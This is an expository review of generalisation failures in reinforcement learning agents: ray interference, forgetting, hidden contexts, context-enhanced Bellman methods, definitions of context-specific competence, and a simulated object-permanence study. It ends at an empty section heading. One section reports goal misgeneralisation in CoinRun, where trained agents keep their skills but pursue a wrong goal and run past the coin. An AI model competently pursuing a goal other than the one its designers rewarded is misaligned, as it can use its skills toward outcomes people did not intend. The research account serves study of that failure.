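An agent that trains on several tasks at once may learn them one after another, with long pauses between them. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) trace this to a combination of two conditions, each fairly harmless on its own: the tasks share some of the network's weights, and the agent learns from data its own actions produce.

Their smallest example has two contexts and two actions, both numbered 1 and 2. The reward is 1 if the action matches the context and 0 if it doesn't. The agent observes the context, so perfect success in both is possible. Its policy has a separate weight for each context, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and a shared weight $\theta_3$ that favours action 1 everywhere. With $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, the probabilities of success are

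$$J_1 = \sigma(\theta_1 + \theta_3), \qquad J_2 = \sigma(\theta_2 - \theta_3).$$

Raising $\theta_3$ helps in context 1 and hurts in context 2. For each task, there is a direction of change in the weights that improves performance fastest. Schaul and colleagues measure the conflict between two tasks by the cosine of the angle between these directions. A cosine of 1 means that the directions are the same, and −1 means that they are opposite. Here the cosine is −1/2 at every setting of the weights.

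The second condition matters because an agent that rarely picks the right action rarely receives a reward from which it could learn. If both contexts are equally frequent and training follows the average update in very small steps, the success probabilities change at the rates

$$\dot{J}_1 = 2u_1^2 - u_1 u_2, \qquad \dot{J}_2 = 2u_2^2 - u_1 u_2, \qquad \text{where } u_k = J_k(1-J_k).$$

Suppose the agent succeeds 10% of the time in context 1 and 50% of the time in context 2. Then $u_1 = 0.09$ and $u_2 = 0.25$, so $J_1$ changes at a rate of about −0.006 and $J_2$ at about +0.10. Performance in context 1 gets worse, although half of all training episodes are in that context. It can recover only when $J_2$ is close to 1 and $u_2$ is small. By then $J_1$ may have dropped to 0.01, where it grows at a rate of about 0.0002, over 600 times more slowly than it would at 0.5. The learning curve plateaus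 until the agent has collected enough chance successes. In supervised learning, where the agent is told the right action each time, both probabilities would rise from these same starting values.

Schaul and colleagues simulated many runs that started with a low success rate. In 20% of them, learning hit a plateau, slowing to a rate of $10^{-5}$ or less. The plateaus disappeared when each context had its own network, and also when the agent collected data by acting at random. With eight contexts and eight actions, a typical run learned about three tasks before the first plateau and then the others mostly one at a time. Each successive plateau took exponentially longer to overcome.

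The agent does eventually learn every task in this model. If training stops on a plateau, however, it will be nearly perfect in some tasks and nearly useless in others, even though it practised all of them equally. It is less clear how much this matters for larger agents. Schaul and colleagues suspect that it explains some plateaus in Atari games, but they did not test this, and they point out that some agents trained on many tasks show no visible plateaus. (Plateaus are also easy to miss, because averaging over many runs smooths them out.)

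### Forgetting

Forgetting has a similar result, but it happens when later training erases a skill the agent already had. This can also happen in the two-context model. Suppose both success rates start at 50%, and the agent first trains only in context 1 until it succeeds 99% of the time. This moves the shared weight so far that success in context 2 falls to 9%. If the agent then trains only in context 2 until it reaches 99% there, success in context 1 drops from 99% to 76%.

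In ray interference, by contrast, both contexts are present throughout training, and the agent never mastered the task that stalls. Both forgetting and ray interference leave the agent good at one task and worse at another, so final scores can't distinguish them, but tracking success on each task during training can. Under forgetting, performance on the weak task rises and later falls, while under ray interference it stays low until the agent has learned the others.

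The remedies also differ. An agent can counter forgetting by rehearsing old tasks while it learns new ones. An agent affected by ray interference already practises every task, but it needs more successes in the weak ones. Schaul and colleagues show that mixing in 10% random actions removes the condition that produces the plateaus, because even an incompetent agent then has some successes to learn from. Policy confounding can also include a kind of forgetting. The T-Maze agents, for example, used the signal near the goal for a while and later ignored it.

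### Contexts that the agent cannot tell apart

Sometimes the agent has no way to match its actions to the context. In the toy problem from Biedenkapp, the action has to differ from a hidden context of 0 or 1. If both contexts are equally likely, the agent can do no better than guess. Now suppose context 0 makes up 90% of episodes and the agent chooses action 1 with probability $q$. Its expected reward is $0.9q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.1 + 0.8q$, which is highest at $q = 1$. The optimal policy therefore always chooses action 1, which succeeds whenever the context is 0 and fails whenever it is 1.

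When actions are continuous, the best single policy is a compromise between contexts. Suppose a robot has to push with a force of 1 in one context and 3 in another, and its loss is the square of its error. If the contexts are equally weighted, its best single force is 2, with a loss of 1 in each. If the context that needs a force of 1 makes up 90% of episodes, the best force is 1.2, and the losses are 0.04 in the common context and 3.24 in the rare one. Biedenkapp argues that this kind of averaging is why agents trained on randomised environments are often suboptimal in individual ones. He supports this with reasoning and earlier studies, but reports no experiment of his own.

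An agent with memory can often do better. If the context in the toy problem stays the same for ten steps and the agent sees its reward after each, it has to guess only on the first step. With equally likely contexts, it averages 9.5 successes out of 10, compared with 5 for an agent that guesses at every step.

### More contexts and more varied ones

Additional training contexts can eliminate a shortcut. In the linear example above, a second level with $g = -1$ requires $w_1 - w_2 = 1$ as well as $w_1 + w_2 = 1$, so $w_2$ must be 0. With $d$ irrelevant inputs instead of one, it generally takes $d + 1$ levels to determine all the weights. Song and colleagues also cite a general bound on the gap between training and test performance. One term is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of levels, so quadrupling the levels halves it. The other term measures how much the available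 policies' results can vary from level to level, and it is zero for policies that ignore the level-specific part of the observation.

CoinRun, a platform game with program-generated levels, was one of the first benchmarks for how well agents play levels they were not trained on. Song and colleagues trained 16 network designs on 100 of its levels. Every design scored 9 or 10 on the training levels, but scores on new levels ranged from 2.5 to 6.5, so training performance was almost no help in choosing between them. In the maze game of OpenAI's later Procgen suite, Ghosh and colleagues saw test performance fall as training on 50 levels continued. These are old results on small networks, but in 2026 Biedenkapp still described poor transfer beyond the training distribution as a major obstacle for the field.

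A larger network doesn't necessarily memorise more. Song and colleagues tested this in a simple control task by showing agents only the level-specific part of the observation, so they could succeed only by memorising. A network with about 600,000 weights could memorise 30 levels but not 50. A different design with 622,000 weights could memorise 2 levels but not 5, and a deeper version of it with 823,000 weights could not memorise even 2. The deepest of the three networks also generalised best in CoinRun. The arrangement of the weights seems to have mattered more than their number.

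Using more training levels helps only if some of them break the shortcut. All 47 training levels in Sonic had a scoreboard, for example, so none of them broke a shortcut that relied on it. If a task family makes up 1% of the distribution, designers must pick at least 459 levels at random to reduce the chance of missing that family to below 1%.

Adding more varied tasks can also make performance worse. Each new task may compete for shared weights, and if the context is hidden, added contexts may require opposite actions in situations that look the same. Biedenkapp therefore advises choosing the distribution of contexts with care, often with a curriculum that controls the order in which the agent meets them. But according to Schaul and colleagues, a curriculum that selects tasks by recent learning progress strengthens the winner-take-all effect, because it gives more practice to the task that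 is already improving.

### Wider experience of the same contexts

An agent can also gather more varied experience without any new contexts. PPO is an on-policy method, so it trains only on data from its current policy. The deep Q-network (DQN) is off-policy and trains on samples from a replay buffer of past experience, so data from its poor early attempts remain in use. In the experiments by Suau and colleagues, DQN continued to perform optimally in both the original and the altered mazes long after it had settled on a policy.

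DQN did well in the icy T-Maze when its replay buffer had room for 100,000 steps. With room for only 10,000, its performance there declined because the buffer soon held only near-identical recent paths. Continuing to take 10% of actions at random solved the problem even with the small buffer. Replacing 20% of the agent's actions with random ones helped PPO.

Random actions did not help in Key2Door, where the agent must pick up a key at one end of a corridor and carry it to a door at the other end. In training, the agent always starts near the key, so it normally has the key by the time it approaches the door. In the test, it starts near the door without the key and walks to the door anyway. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), a follow-up paper, reports that even an agent acting completely at random has the key in 83% of its visits to the cell next to the door, which may explain why noise is not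 enough.

The follow-up proposes a different remedy, giving rare experiences more influence on training. Policy gradient methods such as PPO multiply each update by a score for the action taken. This score can be the action's expected return, called the Q-value, or its advantage, which is the Q-value minus the average value of all the situations the agent treats as the same. The table shows what happens next to the door if the agent attends only to its location. Moving right has a Q-value of 1 with the key and 0 without it, whatever the policy.

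| Probability of choosing the best action | Chance of having the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

With Q-values as scores, each routine success pushes the agent further towards moving right, while the mistake scores 0 and brings no correction. With advantages, the routine success soon has almost no effect on the agent, and the rare mistake has a large one. Suau trained agents with each method in the same three small mazes. Agents trained with advantages did well in both the original and altered versions, while those trained with Q-values did badly in the altered ones.

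PPO normally uses advantages, yet it failed in these mazes in 2023. Suau attributes this to most implementations rescaling the advantages within each batch of data, which cancels the extra influence of rare experiences. In Key2Door, agents trained with this rescaling failed the altered version, so a routine software detail can determine whether an agent checks for the key. Suau draws no conclusions about larger tasks and notes that training on advantages does not guarantee that an agent will rely on the right causes.

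Weltevrede and colleagues studied whether wider experience also helps with new starting positions. They trained DQN agents on 40 configurations of their grid of four rooms, with a buffer that held all 500,000 training steps. The agents began by acting randomly, and five schedules gradually reduced the share of random actions, the shortest over the first 50,000 steps and the longest over the whole of training. Over 100 seeds, return on the training configurations was almost the same for all five schedules, but agents that explored for longer chose the best action in a larger share of the reachable positions.

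They also did better on two sets of 40 test configurations. In one set, only the agent's position and direction were new, so it could have visited every test situation during training. An agent that is optimal in all reachable situations must be optimal there too. The other set had different doorways, which made its situations unreachable during training, so optimality in reachable situations does not explain the improvement there. Weltevrede and colleagues think that broader data led the network to form more general internal representations.

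### The context as an input

If a hidden context forces a compromise, telling the agent the context can avoid this. The robot that has to push with a force of 1 or 3 can then use exactly the right force each time. The usual method is to append the context to the observation, for instance by adding the mass of a load to a list of joint angles. According to Biedenkapp's review, this can help, but not reliably. Some learning algorithms benefit more than others, and the extra input can change learning so much that training needs very different settings.

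In other designs, a separate network takes the context as input and produces some or all of the policy network's weights. Prasanna and colleagues instead fed the context into the model their agent uses to predict its environment. Their agents generalised better beyond the training range than agents that received the context as an ordinary input or trained on randomised contexts without being given the context. Other agents estimate the context from recent observations, and researchers have used this approach on real robots.

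Giving an agent the context as an input does not by itself improve its performance in contexts it never trained in. If every training episode has a mass of 1, the input is always 1, so the training data contain no information about what to do when it is 2.

### Generalising from a single context

In Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, the extra information comes from knowledge of how the environment changes with the context. The method starts from the Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the value of what follows it:

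$$Q(s,a,c) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T^c(s,a)}\Big[R^c + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(s',c)}\, Q(s',a',c)\Big].$$

Here $Q(s,a,c)$ is the expected return of an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and context $c$ and follows its policy from then on. An agent that trains only in context $c_0$ has data on the transitions $T$ and rewards $R$ for $c_0$ alone. The context-enhanced Bellman equation is the same equation with linear approximations of both for other contexts. If $f^{c}(s,a)$ is the next state in an environment without chance, the approximations are

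$$s' \approx f^{c_0} + \partial_c f^{c_0}\,(c - c_0), \qquad R^c \approx R^{c_0} + \partial_c R^{c_0}\,(c - c_0) + \partial_{s'} R^{c_0}\, \partial_c f^{c_0}\,(c - c_0).$$

The last term accounts for the change in reward from arriving in a slightly different state. The method takes a recorded step from the training context, picks a nearby context, shifts the next state and the reward by these formulas, and trains on the result as though the agent had experienced it in that context.

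If the context $c$ is the mass of a cart, a push of strength 1 for one second adds $1/c$ to the cart's speed. The agent trains with $c_0 = 1$, where the derivative of $1/c$ is −1, so the linear approximation of the added speed is $1 - (c-1)$.

| Mass | True gain in speed | Linear approximation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.909 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 1.2 | 0.833 | 0.8 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
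| 3 | 0.333 | −1 | 1.333 |

Near the training context, doubling the distance roughly quadruples the error. Chapman and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, the error in $Q$ likewise has a bound proportional to $(c-c_0)^2$. If that error stays below $\delta$, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best score under the approximate equation is within $2\delta + 2\varepsilon$ of the best score under the true one, provided both policies respond smoothly to the state and context. But even in a smooth environment, the approximation can fail far from the training context. At a mass of 2, it implies that pushing the cart has no effect, and at 3 that the cart moves backwards.

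The guarantee also holds only if the discount factor is low enough. When the next state changes one for one with the current state, as the cart's speed does, the condition is at best $\gamma < 1/(1+L)$, where $L$ is the greatest rate at which the policy's actions change with the state. For $L = 1$, the discount factor must be below 0.5. For a discount factor of 0.9, $L$ must be below 1/9, so the policy's actions can change only very slowly with the state. The method may work well outside these limits, but the theorem then doesn't explain why. Chapman and colleagues report generalisation comparable to that of agents trained on many randomised contexts. Their method needs only one training context, but it also needs the derivatives at every step, so someone must already know the equations that govern the environment.

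The approach fails when a small change in the context makes the reward jump. Suppose the actions are −1 and +1, and the reward is 1 if the action has the same sign as the context and 0 otherwise. An agent that trains at $c_0 = 0.1$ learns to choose +1. Small changes in the context around $c_0$ don't change the reward, so its derivative there is 0. The linear approximation therefore gives action +1 a reward of 1 at $c = -0.1$, where the true reward is 0. Training closer to the boundary doesn't help, because the derivative is 0 everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist.

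The reversal of the right action is not a problem in itself. If the reward is the product of action and context, the right action also changes at $c = 0$, but the approximation is exact and the agent can learn to switch. The two actions earn almost the same reward near zero, so a policy that switches gradually loses very little.

Abrupt changes in outcome are common in physical tasks. For example, a slightly slower ball may no longer clear a gap. Between task families that differ in kind, such as a row of three cups and a floor with twelve holes, there is no derivative that could be used to extend an agent's skill from one to the other.

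## Context-specific competence and the failures it resembles

When an agent succeeds in one task family and fails in another, its ability may be limited to the first family. But it may also have failed because it could not, for example, climb a ramp in the second family, or because it was pursuing something other than the reward. A tester cannot tell which from the two scores alone, and so has to rule out the other explanations before calling the competence context-specific.

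### An exact definition

Let F and G be two task families that require the same ability, such as tracking a hidden object. Suppose that success earns a reward of 1 and that the best possible policy always succeeds in both families, so an agent's regret is simply its failure rate. The agent has context-specific competence, in F as against G, if it meets four conditions:

1. Its regret on new instances of F is low, say at most 0.1, and stays low in variants that break the likely shortcuts.
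2. Its regret in G is high, say at least 0.5.
3. It succeeds in the control tasks of both families, which keep the layout but remove the need for the ability.
4. Both results recur over many instances, and slight changes to the observations do not alter them.

The two thresholds are a matter of choice. An agent that guesses among three hiding places has a regret of 0.67 and counts as failing. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on reasoning in language models, also uses two thresholds. A model lacks the capability if its probability of solving a problem is close to zero, and has it reliably if that probability is above a fixed bound. In between, results vary from one attempt to the next, and a success may be a lucky guess.

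The definition uses families because single results are poor evidence. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) notes that a language model may fail a single test item because the wording is ambiguous or the scoring software misreads the answer, and therefore defines a capability as a stable pattern over groups of items with similar conditions. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (2023) describes each capability of an agent by its preconditions and effects, which an algorithm infers by querying the agent in a simulator. In those terms, a context-specific ability has an extra precondition, such as "the floor is flat".

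### Similar scores with different causes

An invented example shows how the other explanations can produce similar scores. In the flat family, a reward rolls behind one of three screens on a level floor and stays there. In the raised family, the lights go out while the reward moves onto one of three platforms with ramps. When the lights come back on, only one platform has a screen large enough to hide the reward. The control tasks have transparent screens, so the agent can see the reward when it chooses.

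| Cause of failure | Flat, hidden | Flat, visible | Raised, hidden | Raised, visible | Further result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks hidden objects only on flat floors | 95% | 95% | 33% | 95% | Still 95% on a flat floor if the reward moves in the dark |
| Cannot climb ramps | 95% | 95% | 0% | 0% | Gets stuck at the foot of the ramp |
| Goes to where it last saw the reward | 95% | 95% | 0% | 95% | 0% on a flat floor if the reward moves in the dark |
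| Pursues the brightest object, which is a lamp in the raised family | 95% | 95% | 0% | 0% | Climbs up to the lamp in 95% of episodes |
| Often acts at random | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | Fails on different instances in each run |
| Reacts badly to slight changes in the image | 95% | 95% | 20% | 20% | Back to 95% after a small correction of the brightness |

Only the first agent has context-specific competence. The controls identify the agent that cannot climb, because it fails even when it can see the reward. Burden and colleagues note that experimenters who work with primates or chicks can usually assume that the animal wants food and can walk to it. An artificial agent may be unable to do that, so their test set includes basic tasks that only require it to reach a visible reward, use ramps and avoid lava.

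A control can also remove demands other than the one it is meant to isolate. When the reward is visible, the agent doesn't need to remember where it is, so an agent that tracks hidden objects but forgets their locations after two seconds would pass the control and fail the test. The tester can check for this by varying how long the reward stays hidden.

Substitute strategies are harder to detect because they produce successes. In an example from Burden and colleagues, a reward rolls to the left behind a screen. An agent without object permanence may still find it, but only because walking forward and turning left has earned it rewards before. Going to the place where the reward was last visible is a better substitute. It works in most of their tests but fails in tasks modelled on an experiment with chicks, where it would lead the agent into lava.

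A strategy is not a substitute merely because people solve the task differently. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) distinguish mechanisms that are necessary for a task from those that are only sufficient. They found that feedback connections might not be necessary for a kind of visual reasoning that earlier researchers thought required them. The objection to the "last seen" strategy is that it fails where an agent that tracked the object would succeed.

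Random unreliability can look like context-specific competence when there are few tests. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time in each of five families, and the tester runs three episodes per family. The chance that the agent wins all three episodes in at least one family and loses all three in at least one other is

$$1 - 2\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^5 + \left(\tfrac{6}{8}\right)^5 \approx 0.21.$$

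If an agent succeeds in half of its episodes on average, the chance of at least 18 successes in 20 episodes of a given family is about 0.0002, so a large difference between families is very unlikely to be luck.

Sensitivity to small changes of input is the other common meaning of "non-robust". Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses the word for features of an image that people cannot perceive but that change a network's decision. Her method takes a game state $s$ and looks for the small change, of fixed size, that leads to a state $\hat{s}$ with the largest value of

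$$\max_a Q(\hat{s},a) - Q(\hat{s},a^*),$$

where $a^*$ is the action that the network preferred before the change and $Q$ is its own estimate of an action's value. A large difference means that the network now rates another action far above its earlier favourite, although a person would see no difference in the image. In Atari games, Korkmaz found such unstable directions even in policies that had gone through special training against them.

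This kind of failure occurs within a single task family and disappears when the tester restores the original image, whereas a context-specific agent fails in G even with clean images. An agent can have both problems, and one that is "robust" in Korkmaz's sense may still be useless in an unfamiliar task family.

### The coin that moved

Researchers had discussed agents that pursue the wrong goal since at least 2016, but the first demonstrations in deep reinforcement learning came in 2021, from experiments that included the platform game CoinRun. jbkjr and Langosco (2021) first reported them in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, and Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) published the full paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained CoinRun agents with PPO on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and then tested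 them with the coin in a random reachable place. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin.

The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. The behaviour was the same across ten random seeds. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but appears to pursue a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. They call it a capability failure when the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level.

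An agent that gets stuck and an agent that runs past the coin both get zero reward, but the first needs better skills and the second needs training levels in which "go right" and "get the coin" require different actions. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, goal misgeneralisation became much rarer. A commenter on the first report, adamShimi, said it fell by a factor of three, and noticed that capability failures became more frequent as the share of randomly placed coins grew. He guessed that a few randomly placed coins teach an agent to try something more complicated than running right before it is good enough to do it.

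Langosco and colleagues also consider a wrong goal more dangerous than incompetence. An incompetent agent can cause accidents, but a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

They define the difference formally by comparing two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$ through the environment. One assumes that the agent pursues some objective $R$, and the other that it is a "device" $d$, a fixed policy that does not optimise anything. Each explanation averages over many possibilities, with prior weights $\eta$:

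$$p_{agt}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{agt}(R), \qquad p_{dev}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{dev}(d).$$

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if it earns a low reward in the test and $p_{agt}$ is on average greater than $p_{dev}$. In a small grid, these two quantities gave a 0.9999 probability that a policy that walked to the goal's old location was an agent. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, and sensible priors are hard to choose.

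### Where the distinction blurs

"Go right" is a very simple goal, and may be only a habit. Several other goals, such as reaching the wall, would explain the same runs. To distinguish going right from reaching the wall, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent passed through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which supports "go right".

PPO trains two components, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. In the experiment with the permeable wall, the critic gave the highest value to positions next to the wall, but the actor moved past them. A visible coin had no significant effect on the critic's estimates. So the actor and the critic seem to have learned different substitutes for the coin, and it isn't clear which substitute should count as the agent's goal.

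A more serious difficulty is that the agent may not recognise the coin in its new position. Langosco and colleagues mention this possibility in their introduction. If so, the agent lacks a perceptual skill, and its failure is at least partly one of capability. jbkjr and Langosco looked for evidence inside the network. When the coin was at the end of the level, one internal feature seemed to detect coins. With coins in random places, no single feature did, although several responded to coins together with saws or coloured ground. They called these results somewhat inconclusive. Another commenter, Jacob Hilton, pointed out that the network came from one version of CoinRun and the test levels from a slightly different one, so more had changed than the coin's position.

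A small readout trained to predict the coin's position from the network's internal activity could help test whether the network represents where the coin is. If the readout fails on levels with moved coins, the network probably does not represent the coin's position, and "wrong goal" is a misleading description. If it succeeds, the network contains the information, but the policy may still not use it.

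Sometimes it is also unclear which goal is wrong. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow objects, and the training did not distinguish between those goals.

### Competence and performance

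Suppose a tester has ruled out all five other explanations, and the agent still tracks hidden objects in one task family but not in another. According to one tradition in psychology, the agent may have object permanence despite the failure. In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge. Performance also depends on memory, attention and chance. An English speaker may fail to follow a sentence with three nested clauses unaided but understand it with pencil and paper. Pencil and paper don't teach the speaker any grammar, so the speaker must have known it already.

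Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machines. When an image classifier makes a mistake that no person would make, it may lack some human capacity, or it may only face constraints that people don't. Firestone therefore asks for "species-fair" comparisons, which equalise such constraints before anyone draws conclusions about capacities. According to *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Hu and Frank showed that additional task demands can mask a model's abilities. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes another bias that makes comparisons unfair, "anthropofabulation", in which researchers score nonhuman performance against an inflated picture of human competence.

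Almost any failure can be explained away like this. A defender of "go left", the policy that always opens the left door, could claim that it knows where the prize is but can't show this because the green door is in an unfamiliar position. For the claim to have any content, the defender must name the obstacle in advance, and removing the obstacle must restore success without making the ability unnecessary. For an agent that cannot climb, one can lower the platforms and leave the reward hidden. If the agent then finds the reward, it already had the competence. But moving the green door back to the left turns family B into family A, where "go left" succeeds without any information about green doors.

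A test of competence requires the ability being tested and removes as many other demands as possible. This is roughly the reverse of a control task, which removes the demand for that ability and keeps the others. If an agent passes the controls in G and still cannot find the hidden reward, few other obstacles could explain its failure.

### What the agent would do if it tried

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer a more direct account. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". A model can therefore have a capability that it never uses, and occasional success by luck is not enough to count as having one.

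This account fits the cases above quite well. An agent stuck at the foot of a ramp is trying to reach the reward and failing, so it lacks the capability to reach rewards on platforms. The CoinRun agent does not try to get the coin, so its low score is weak evidence about whether it could. An agent that tracks hidden objects only on flat floors tries in both task families but has the capability in only one. The account gives no reason to dismiss its success on flat floors as unreal, or to credit it with tracking hidden objects everywhere.

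It is much less clear what it means for a policy to try. A tester can ask a language model to do a task, but most agents in this field cannot receive instructions. One could train the CoinRun agent on moved coins until it pursues them, but this training might also teach it to recognise coins in unfamiliar places, and it would then succeed because of a capability it gained during the training.

Philosophers know this problem from work on dispositions, such as the disposition of a glass to break when struck. C. B. Martin imagined a dead wire with a device that makes it live the moment anyone connects it to a battery. The wire would conduct if connected, even though it is unable to conduct while unconnected. Further training can similarly give an agent an ability it lacked, so the conditional account is more useful when the change that makes the agent try is small and brings no new information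 about the task.

### Ability as a property of agent and context

Both accounts treat ability as a property the agent can carry from one situation to another. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, instead define intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully and argue that it belongs to a system of agent and context together, because an agent's performance usually changes when its context does.

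Barack and Jaegle's main example, adapted from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, concerns three people with Alzheimer's disease. Otto wanders around Manhattan and eventually reaches the museum, because the street grid limits how badly he can get lost. Notto has a notebook with directions and gets there quickly. Wotto has lost his phone in the woods and cannot get back to his car. Barack and Jaegle reason that a thing disposed to do something must do it under suitable conditions unless something interferes. Wotto fails although nothing interferes, so the disposition to navigate cannot belong to a person alone. In Manhattan, the right candidate is Otto together with the street grid.

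They consider an obvious reply. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but nobody thinks the carbon dioxide is part of the plant, so why should the street grid be part of what navigates? They answer that a feature of the context belongs to the system only if it is specific to the type of task. Otto needs oxygen for tennis and mathematics as well as for navigation, so oxygen isn't part of the system. This answer depends heavily on what counts as a separate type of task. The street grid also helps Otto deliver parcels and meet friends, and if these are separate types of task, the grid isn't part of the system either.

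On this view, the ability to track hidden objects belongs to the agent and its environment together, so it is no puzzle that the agent can track them on flat floors but not with platforms. There is no further fact about whether the agent "really" has the ability. This is a good reason not to say "the agent has object permanence" without mentioning the tests.

The view is much less useful for predicting what will happen in a new task family. If every change of context created a new system, no result would be evidence about any other. Barack and Jaegle avoid this by separating variables, which can change while the system stays the same, from parameters, which cannot. But they do not say which features are which, and they state that their view is compatible with treating most features as variables or all of them as parameters. A tester needs to know, because if the height of the platform is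 a variable, success on flat floors is evidence about raised ones. Only experiments can settle this, by measuring how far the agent's behaviour carries over when the context changes.

### Uneven mastery in children

Developmental psychologists have studied a similar question for decades. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget showed children a ball of clay, rolled it into a sausage and asked whether anything had changed. Many children understand by about seven or eight that the amount of clay is the same, but they typically think until nine or ten that its weight has changed, and until eleven or twelve that its volume has. The same reasoning seems to apply each time, since nobody has added or removed any clay. Piaget called this unevenness horizontal décalage, from the French word for a gap or time lag.

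An eight-year-old who answers correctly about conservation of amount seems to have some grasp of conservation, since such a child can often explain the answer and apply it to new shapes. Failure with another property or material is therefore weak evidence that the child lacks the ability everywhere. Likewise, if an agent finds hidden rewards on flat floors in every variant a tester can think of, failure elsewhere is weak evidence that it lacks the ability entirely.

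Décalage only names the pattern, though, and critics have long complained that Piaget never properly explained it. The pattern was awkward for his theory, in which children at a given stage have general structures of thought that should apply to any material. The questions may also differ in difficulty. Children usually answer the one about volume by predicting how far the clay will raise the water in a glass, so they need to know something about water as well as clay. Part of the unevenness may therefore come from a missing supporting skill.

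The analogy with artificial agents is also limited because an agent does not develop further once its training has ended. Children who understand one case usually come to understand the others within a few years, so there is some reason to regard their first success as the beginning of a general ability.

One can still test whether what the agent learned in F is useful in G by training it further in G and comparing it with a new agent trained there from scratch. If the experienced agent learns much faster, something it learned in F carries over. This might only be better steering, so the comparison should include a third agent that has practised the control tasks of F but never had to find a hidden reward. If the first agent also learns faster than the third, it has probably learned something about hidden objects that is not tied to flat floors.

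## Simulated agents that pass some object-permanence tests and fail others

To test whether a method can tell context-specific competence from failures that resemble it, researchers need agents whose real abilities are known. Burden and colleagues thought it extremely difficult to train a varied set of such agents, so they simulated them. Half the group, Team A, wrote rules for 30 agents, such as "passes 95% of instances, but only 10% of those with lava", and generated each agent's results on a large set of hidden-object tests. The other half, Team B, saw the results but not the rules, and tried to work out what each agent could do.

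### The test battery

The tests come from O-PIAAGETS, short for "Object-Permanence In Animal-AI: Generalisable Test Suites". Animal-AI is a 3D simulator in which an agent with a first-person view searches an arena for rewards. The full battery has over 13,000 instances that require object permanence and over 250,000 simpler ones that don't. Burden and colleagues used a small part of it, with three task families adapted from research on animals.

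- **Cups.** A green reward drops out of sight behind one of three walls. The agent has to cross a ramp to reach a wall, sometimes avoiding lava, and cannot go back if it takes the wrong ramp. The model for this family is an experiment in which primates choose between three upturned cups.
- **Grid.** The reward disappears into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor.
- **Chick.** The agent watches a reward roll away. The lights go out for several time steps, and in the dark the reward swerves and rolls behind a wall. When the lights come back on, there is only one place where it could be hiding. An agent that assumes the reward still exists can infer where it is without having seen it go there. The original experiments used day-old chicks.

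Each family has control tasks in which the reward stays visible because the walls are transparent or absent, or the holes are too shallow to hide it. Separate basic tasks test whether the agent can approach a reward, avoid lava and use ramps.

| Group | Instances that require object permanence | Instances that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Cups | 359 | 239 |
| Grid | 191 | 239 |
| Chick | 36 | 1,195 |
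| Basic tasks | 0 | 521 |

These numbers come from the paper's description of the battery. They add up to 2,780, but the paper gives a total of 2,188, so at least one figure must be wrong.

### The 30 agents

Team A designed four classes of agent.

Agents 1 to 5 are reference agents, included for comparison. Agent 1 passes everything, agents 2, 3 and 5 pass each instance with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9 respectively, and agent 4 imitates a random walk.

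Each of the *Achilles heel agents* (6 to 14, 17 and 18) has object permanence but also one weakness. Agent 6 passes 95% of instances without lava and 10% of those with it, and agent 9 has the same problem with ramps. Agent 11 has poor eyesight, so its success rate rises from 10% for the smallest rewards to 90% for large ones. Agent 12 passes 95% of instances when the reward is on the right, 60% when it is in the middle and 30% when it is on the left.

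*Fraudsters* (15 and 16) do not have object permanence. They use the "last seen" strategy, which fails only in some of the chick tasks.

*Context-specific agents* (19 to 30) are the ones labelled "non-robust OP". Each can do the basic tasks and one or two of the three families. Odd-numbered agents always pass in the families they can do and always fail in the others. Even-numbered agents pass with probability 0.75 in the families they can do and 0.1 in the others.

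| Agents | Families they can do |
|---|---|
| 19 and 20 | Chick |
| 21 and 22 | Grid |
| 23 and 24 | Cups |
| 25 and 26 | Chick and grid |
| 27 and 28 | Cups and grid |
| 29 and 30 | Chick and cups |

(The paper's appendix calls agents 26 to 30 "cognitive pathology" instead of "context-specific", but their rules follow the same pattern.)

### How a measurement layout works

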